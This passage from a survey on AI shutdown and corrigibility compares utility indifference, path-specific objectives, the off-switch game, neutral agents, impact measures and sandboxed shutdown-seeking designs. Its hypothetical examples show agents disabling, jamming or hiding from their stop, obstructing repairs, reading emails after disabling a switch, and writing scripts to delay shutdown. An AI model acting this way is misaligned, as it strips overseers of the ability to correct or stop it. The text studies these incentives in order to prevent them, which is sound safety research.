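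On the direct route, a stop after 2 steps leaves the robot with −2 points instead of 6. If designers give it 8 points whenever somebody stops it there, the two outcomes are equal. On the 5-step route behind the shelves, they would give it 7. Each route then scores the same whether or not the robot is stopped, and the direct route scores highest because it is the shortest. The designers don't need to know about the boxes or the shelves, but they have to define what counts as a shutdown and calculate what the robot would have scored without it.

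The compensated robot has no reason to disable its stop, but also no reason to maintain it. Reconnecting a loose cable would take a step, so it leaves the cable alone. It also has no reason to avoid pointless stops. Suppose another 4-step route leads through a crowded aisle where somebody always stops it. That route is worth 6 points too, so the robot might take it every day and deliver nothing.

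Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly criticize the work of Soares and colleagues, which at best left a robot indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* adds that utility indifference doesn't make an agent honest or ensure that any new agents it creates will accept shutdown.

### Leaving part of the world out of the reward

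Path-specific objectives apply a similar idea to any part of the world that designers don't want the agent to exploit. Farquhar and colleagues call such a part "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for it and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs might qualify, because designers may be unable to rank beliefs from good to bad, or may think it wrong to try. The mechanism that calculates an agent's reward might also qualify, because even though designers know how they want it to behave, an agent that tampers with it could remove the penalty for tampering.

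The designers name the delicate part, Z, and choose a default action, ā. They then score each possible action a as follows:

score of a = E[U if the agent does a, but Z develops as it would have under ā]

As before, U is the total reward. The agent gets no credit for anything it gains by influencing Z, so it has no control incentive over Z.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gets it there late, for 1 point. A short path would be worth 10 points, but a person is standing on it beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. With the new score, the agent's rewards are calculated as if the person had stayed put. The short path is then worth nothing, so the agent takes the long one.

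Farquhar and colleagues concede that a penalty for pushing would also have worked in such a simple case. Their agent still reacts to changes it had no reason to cause. If one of its occasional random moves knocks the person into the river, the agent takes the short path and doesn't help the person out, since it gets no reward for helping.

The designers of the delivery robot could treat the state of the stop as the delicate part and the direct route as the default. The detour over the button then scores 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−2) = 1, because the score is calculated as if the stop still worked. But the route behind the shelves keeps its value of 3.25, because it hides the robot from the operator without changing the state of the stop. To remove that advantage too, the designers have to treat the operator's decision as delicate.

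| Route | Ordinary reward | With compensation for stops | Stop delicate | Stop and operator's decision delicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Over the button | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Pushing the box onto the button | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Behind the shelves | 3.25 | 5 | 3.25 | 1.5 |

Designers therefore don't have to list routes, but they can still overlook something by drawing the boundary of the delicate part too narrowly. They also have to estimate how that part would have developed under the default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted default policy if possible. Otherwise, designers can use a rule for how the delicate part usually changes, or assume it doesn't change.

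Farquhar and colleagues tried all three versions in the simulated news service that Krueger and colleagues had built. They treated users' interests, but not their loyalty, as delicate, reasoning that a recommender may win people over with good service but shouldn't try to change their tastes. The selection process compared recommenders by the clicks they would have received if users' interests had followed the default course.

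Over 100 runs, all three versions slowed the change in users' interests. They caused no meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15 per cent to training time. Loyalty changed as much as before, as intended. Krueger and colleagues' remedy, which moved learners between copies of the environment, reduced the drift in interests at first but later increased it, because it also made the recommenders more accurate.

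However, none of the three versions stopped the drift. In this simulation, users become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations change their interests. An accurate recommender changes those interests faster because it shows users the same topics more often.

The method therefore assumes what Farquhar and colleagues call stability, meaning that if the agent has no incentive to influence the delicate part, any influence it still has is unlikely to do harm. They compare this to a computer that makes users type out a full command before it deletes their work, which prevents accidents but not sabotage. Their method is meant for systems in which accidents are rare and sabotage is easy.

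Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people are used to being influenced from many directions. The experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this, because people's opinions shifted within seven weeks of switching to the algorithmic feed. If the algorithm had no incentive to change anyone's opinions, a path-specific objective would not have prevented the shift. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that one example can show that a system is unstable, but nobody yet knows how to prove that a system is stable.

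Designers also can't generally measure path-specific effects over several steps by experiment, because these effects involve combinations of events that never happen together. Designers need a simulation or further assumptions about cause and effect.

### A robot that is unsure what people want

Utility indifference gives a robot no reason to keep its off-switch working. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for a design that does. In their off-switch game, the robot's only aim is to do what is best for a particular human, but it isn't sure what that is. It has three options:

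- act at once, bypassing the off-switch
- propose the action and wait, so that the human can either allow it or switch the robot off
- switch itself off, which is worth 0

Suppose the robot thinks an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot waits for the human to decide, a human who never makes mistakes allows the action when it is good and switches the robot off when it is bad. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot gains 4 points by leaving its switch alone, because the human's decision depends on whether the action is good, which the robot didn't know.

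Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, the value of waiting is

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

The value of waiting falls below 2, the value of acting at once, when e is above 0.4. This threshold equals the robot's own probability that the action is bad. More generally, if the action is good with probability q, acting is worth 20q − 10 and waiting is worth 10q − 10e. When q is at least one half, waiting is better if e is less than 1 − q. So the robot defers only if the human makes mistakes less often than the robot would by acting without asking.

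A robot that is 95 per cent sure of itself defers to a human who errs up to 5 per cent of the time. If it is completely sure, it defers only to a human who never errs. Learning more about what people want can therefore weaken the robot's reason to wait, and if what it learned is wrong, the off-switch may fail when people need it most. However, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that deference isn't always desirable. For example, a self-driving car taking a lone toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off.

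They also consider a human who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The chance that this person allows an action worth U is

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−U/β)),

where a larger β means more mistakes. With β at 10, the person decides wrongly about 27 per cent of the time when 10 points are at stake, but only about 0.005 per cent of the time when 100 points are. This makes deference most attractive in the most serious cases. But people may also find a serious decision harder, especially if it is unfamiliar or they can't follow what the robot is doing.

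*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any robot beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) gives the same basic warning, that a robot has less reason to defer if it is too certain and knows the human is irrational.

In the 2025 paper *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, which Thorstad cites as a challenge to this approach, the philosopher Sven Neth disputes that uncertainty secures a robot's deference. The proof that it does resembles a theorem in decision theory that free information never has negative value. It therefore assumes that the robot values information in the way the theorem requires, and that the human's decision reveals what she actually prefers. Training a robot to be uncertain does not ensure that either assumption holds.

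*The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that the robot may have other ways to learn what the human wants. Suppose the human errs 20 per cent of the time, so that waiting is worth 4 in the example above. If the robot could disable its switch and then work out her wishes from her emails with an error rate of 10 per cent, that would be worth 5. The robot would therefore do better to disable the switch and read the emails before deciding.

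*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* cites Garber and colleagues' finding that when the human and the robot observe different things, giving the human more information can make the robot less likely to wait.

The designers of such a robot must specify whose decisions count as evidence, how reliable those decisions are and how uncertain the robot should be at the start, but they don't have to list any forbidden actions. The argument for the design is mainly mathematical. Cullen and colleagues observe that many proposals for the shutdown problem are either difficult to implement with machine learning or hard to test on today's agents.

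### A robot with no preference about when it stops

Thornley has proposed and, with others, tested a design that relies on incomplete preferences, which leave some options unranked. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) connects the two approaches by treating a shutdown instruction as part of a game in which a robot learns what a human wants.

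Thornley's agent ranks runs of the same length but has no preference between runs of different lengths. Cullen and colleagues define an agent as preferring one option to another if it always chooses the first, and as having no preference if it chooses between them at random. Designers have to define when a run ends and identify the available lengths, but they don't have to list the ways an agent could prolong a run.

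Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, first tested a reward that trains agents to behave this way. The agent plays the same small game many times, and its reward for collecting a coin is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here c is the value of the coin, and m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of the length it chose. A short run that collects the maximum therefore earns as much as a long run that does the same. The rest of the formula discourages the agent from repeating the same length. In it, λ is a number between 0 and 1, i is the number of the current run, k is the number of available lengths, and a is how often the agent has already chosen its current length.

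Suppose λ is 0.9 and there are two lengths. If an agent chose the long run in each of its first four games, choosing it again in the fifth multiplies its reward by 0.9² = 0.81, while choosing the short run multiplies it by 0.9⁻², or about 1.23. The agent can't see or remember its earlier choices, so it can't deliberately switch to the length it has used less, and the best it can do is choose at random. Thornley and colleagues prove that an agent which maximises this reward chooses each length equally often and does as well as possible within each length.

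Earlier work had tested the reward in only one gridworld. Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 gridworlds of up to five by five cells and tested them on 200 others. Each gridworld contained coins and a button that delayed shutdown. The researchers scored neutrality from 0, for an agent that always chooses the same length of time before shutdown, to 1, for one that chooses two lengths equally often. They measured usefulness as the share of available coins the agent collected, given the length it had chosen.

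| Agent | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| PPO, new reward | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| A2C, new reward | 0.77 | 0.74 |

PPO and A2C are two standard learning algorithms. An agent that chose the longer run 79 per cent of the time would have a neutrality of about 0.75, so that score is further from an even split than it sounds. The ordinary agents collected a larger share of the coins in the training gridworlds, but the others did better in new ones, and Cullen and colleagues suspect that random choice kept those agents from memorising the training examples.

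Outside such games, an agent rarely knows exactly when a run will end, so it rarely faces a simple choice between a long run and a short one. Thornley proves that under further conditions, an agent with these preferences will not give anything up to make one length more likely and another less likely. This eases the worry that an agent that chooses between run lengths at random may sometimes resist shutdown.

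Suppose the delivery robot can jam the stop signal, which loses it 1 point but reduces the chance of a stop from 50 per cent to 1 per cent. An ordinary robot jams the signal, because its expected reward rises from 2 to 0.01 × (−3) + 0.99 × 5 = 4.92. A neutral robot compares jamming with not jamming separately for each length of time it might run. Jamming gives it −3 points instead of −2 if somebody stops it, and 5 instead of 6 if nobody does, so it doesn't jam the signal. If jamming lost it no points, however, this comparison wouldn't determine what the robot does, because it would be no worse off in either case.

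Cullen and colleagues also trained four language models with 8 to 20 billion parameters. In October 2026 they corrected their first results, which had partly depended on the order of the options. In the corrected version of *Towards shutdownable agents*, the models choose when to be shut down and how well to do a described task. After training, their neutrality was between 0.65 and 0.88, and they nearly always chose the better work when the shutdown time was the same.

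A harder test let the models influence when they would be shut down, but doing so would lower their scores. In one example, a model has a 65 per cent chance of an early shutdown, in which case its work would score 3, and a 35 per cent chance of a later one, in which case it would score 9. The model can write a script that reduces the chance of early shutdown to 25 per cent, but the scores fall to 1 and 7. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, but a neutral model should refuse to write it because its work would score lower whichever time it was shut down.

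Models given the new training chose to influence shutdown less often than models given ordinary training. The difference was 5 to 20 percentage points, or 17 to 27 points when the expected gain was small. The models had never seen such a gamble in training, so the result suggests that the effect carries over to new kinds of decision. But they only answered multiple-choice questions and had no real switch to interfere with.

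Thorstad objects that neutral agents lose too much performance. In one example, a game lasts two steps, but pressing a button extends it to five. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins, whereas a neutral agent presses it only half the time. If the long game offered 100 coins and the short game offered 1, the neutral agent would collect 50.5 on average instead of 100 and still have a perfect usefulness score. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who won't pay his taxes because he would be richer that way whether or not he goes to jail, ignoring that not paying makes jail more likely.

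Cullen and colleagues agree that the total number of coins is closer to what people usually mean by usefulness. But an agent that scored well on that measure would always choose the longer run, and they expect agents with that preference to resist shutdown. They hope companies can use the method to train agents that remain fully useful when they can't affect how long they run.

The dispute is mostly about whether this loss is worth accepting, and Thorstad thinks the case for accepting it rests on exaggerated fears. Operators could recover some of the loss by extending a run themselves when the extra time is worthwhile. The loss is harder to recover when an agent has to protect itself to do its job. For example, if a flat battery counts as the end of a run, a neutral robot won't give up a point to recharge.

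### Penalising change of any kind

Impact measures penalise an agent for changing the world, whatever it changes, so designers don't have to list what the agent might damage. They must still decide how to measure change, what to compare the result with and how heavily to weigh the penalty.

Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, measures how many possibilities an agent destroys. In its simplest form,

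penalty = situations the agent can no longer reach ÷ all situations,

where the top line counts only situations that it could have reached if it had done nothing. Imagine a ten-by-ten warehouse with a robot, a box and a lamp, which is either intact or broken. There are 100 × 99 × 2 = 19,800 possible situations. If the robot could have reached them all but breaks the lamp for good, it loses half of them, so the penalty is 0.5. Suppose it could save one step by knocking over the lamp. Any weight above 2 makes the shortcut a bad choice, even though nobody has told the robot that lamps matter. However, the description of the warehouse has to include the lamp.

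This measure is less suitable for an off-switch. A stopped robot can't reach anything new, so the measure counts a stop as an enormous loss compared with sitting undisturbed in the depot. The penalty could then give the robot another reason to avoid being switched off.

Attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, looks at goals instead of situations. Designers choose some auxiliary goals and penalise the agent for changing how well it could achieve them. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a version for agents that can't observe everything:

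penalty = (1/k) × sum over i of |E[uᵢ before the action] − E[uᵢ after it]|

The k auxiliary measures u₁, u₂ and so on have values between 0 and 1. One of them can be whether the off-switch works. If the robot pushes a box onto the off-switch and blocks it, that measure falls from 1 to 0. The penalty is 1 if this is the only measure, but 0.2 if there are four others that don't change. Designers can therefore weaken the protection of the off-switch unintentionally by adding more measures.

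The vertical bars make the measure count improvements as change too. That can be useful because it discourages an agent from gaining power it doesn't need. But if the stop is broken and the robot repairs it, the measure rises from 0 to 1 and the robot gets the same penalty as for breaking it. The simple form of relative reachability counts only losses, so it does not penalize this increase.

The baseline, which is the state the result is compared with, can also create unwanted incentives. Nayebi's formula uses the world as it was before the action. Suppose a technician is about to disconnect the button for a minute to replace it. The robot will get a penalty when the button stops working, so it has a reason to obstruct the technician.

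Designers could instead compare the result with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing all along. The technician would have disconnected the button anyway, so the robot gets no penalty for letting the work go ahead. But suppose the robot earns a reward for catching a parcel about to fall off a conveyor belt. The parcel would have been smashed if the robot had done nothing, so once the robot has collected the reward, it can reduce its penalty by smashing the parcel itself.

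Comparing each action only with doing nothing at that moment removes this incentive, because the parcel is now safe if the robot does nothing. But the baseline then includes any harm that the robot's earlier actions will cause if it does nothing. If it has caused a leak, doing nothing lets the water run, so the penalty gives it no reason to turn off the tap.

### Ranking the goals

Nayebi's paper combines several of these ideas. His agent has five goals, in order of priority:

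1. Wait for a human's approval instead of acting alone or switching itself off.
2. Keep the off-switch as accessible as it was.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Have little impact, measured by the formula above.
5. Do the task.

If a single reward combined all of these goals, a valuable enough task might outweigh the rest. Nayebi prevents this by limiting the task reward and giving the more important goals large enough weights. In a simplified case with only waiting and the task, waiting for approval scores +1 and acting alone scores −1, so acting alone lowers the total score by twice the weight on waiting. If the task reward must stay between −10 and 10, acting alone can gain at most 20 points from the task, so any weight above 10 is enough to make waiting score higher.

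The earlier penalty of 3 points for disabling the stop failed because the value of a delivery could rise without limit. Nayebi's weights have to be larger than in the simplified case because they must also outweigh what the agent could gain by lying or causing irreversible changes. Fixed weights still work as long as the task reward stays within its limit.

Nayebi proves that in a single decision, an agent whose goals are suitably weighted always waits for approval when it can, keeps its off switch as accessible as before, tells the truth and otherwise does its task as well as possible. A further theorem covers agents that make many decisions and create other agents. If the trained goals are slightly wrong, the guarantee weakens gradually. In the single-decision case, the bound on the probability of a violation grows in proportion to the error.

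Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, this agent doesn't need to believe that the human is right. Waiting is its highest priority, so it defers even when it is confident in its own judgment or the human is mistaken. For the same reason, it would defer to the toddler in the self-driving car. It would also send people many approval requests, and Anthropic's study found that few testers refused a dangerous one.

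The rule about the switch also has a weakness, because it penalises any expected change in whether the switch works, including a repair. Soares and colleagues wanted a correctable agent to repair its shutdown button, but Nayebi's restatement of their conditions leaves this out.

Nayebi's approach requires designers to supply measures of truthfulness, impact and access to the off switch, and he acknowledges that learning these accurately is the main remaining difficulty. He also shows that obedience and benefit are independent in general, so a correctable agent may do no good. He proves that his agent is beneficial on average only if people are vigilant and shutdown is safe, conditions similar to those Carey and Everitt require.

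### An AI that wants to be off

Conitzer develops an idea that Martin and colleagues, and later Goldstein and Robinson, had explored. Designers give the AI the primary goal of being shut down and the secondary goal of doing useful work. As long as it can't reach its shutdown button, the best it can do is help people. If it becomes more capable than its designers intended, it switches itself off.

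The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes, with the button between them. The designers make the outer one as strong as possible and the inner one deliberately weak. Any dangerous ability should open the inner sandbox before the AI can use that ability for anything else. For example, designers worried about unrestricted internet access could set up a public website and shut the AI down as soon as it causes a visit. If they fear manipulation, they could provide puzzles about what other people are thinking, which should be easier than manipulating a real person.

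The designers therefore have to list dangerous abilities instead of dangerous actions. Conitzer sketches a proof that they will never create a dangerous AI this way, but it needs four assumptions:

1. For every dangerous level of ability, a lower level is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
2. Developers test an AI between those two levels before they build a stronger one.
3. That AI escapes and presses the button immediately.
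4. People then stop building stronger systems.

Conitzer calls these assumptions strong and uses them to show what could go wrong. Designers may overlook a dangerous ability, or progress may jump past the level they meant to test. People may respond to a shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox, because they want the AI to keep working for them. They could also become so dependent on the AI that it would be a disaster if it eventually managed to switch itself off.

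The goal itself is hard to specify. An AI whose only goal is to be off might achieve this destructively, or create other AIs to keep it off. If it has been trained to complete every task, it may postpone the shutdown until it finishes its work. Conitzer suggests using impact measures so that the AI presses the button and does little else. He presents the design as one of several safeguards, to be added after developers have made the AI's useful work as safe as they can.

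### Adding these methods to a ban

Even an incomplete ban can make a change of goals more effective. When a delivery is worth 20 points, the detour over the button is worth 14 and the direct route 7, so designers need a penalty of more than 7 to deter the robot. If they have blocked every disabling route shorter than 9 steps, the best remaining disabling route is worth 11, and a penalty of more than 4 is enough. They can then make a larger error in setting the penalty and still deter the robot.

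Neutral agents benefit in a similar way. Their training is supposed to stop them from sacrificing anything to influence their shutdown, but it doesn't determine what they do when they can influence it without a sacrifice. A ban can rule out the easy methods that require no sacrifice, such as editing a shutdown script that the agent has permission to change. The methods that the designers missed are then more likely to require giving something up, so a neutral agent has a reason to avoid them.

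In the off-switch game, physically protecting the switch prevents the robot from disabling it first and learning what people want later. The robot's uncertainty about what people want still gives it a reason to propose actions honestly and wait for an answer, which a ban on touching the switch does not.

Some combinations of safeguards cause problems. Conitzer's AI has to be able to press its own shutdown button, so a general ban on touching off-switches would disable that safeguard. And if a robot may not touch its stop mechanism and is also penalized whenever the mechanism changes, it has two reasons not to repair it. The designers would have to assign repairs to somebody else and make sure that the robot neither hides faults nor obstructs the repairs.
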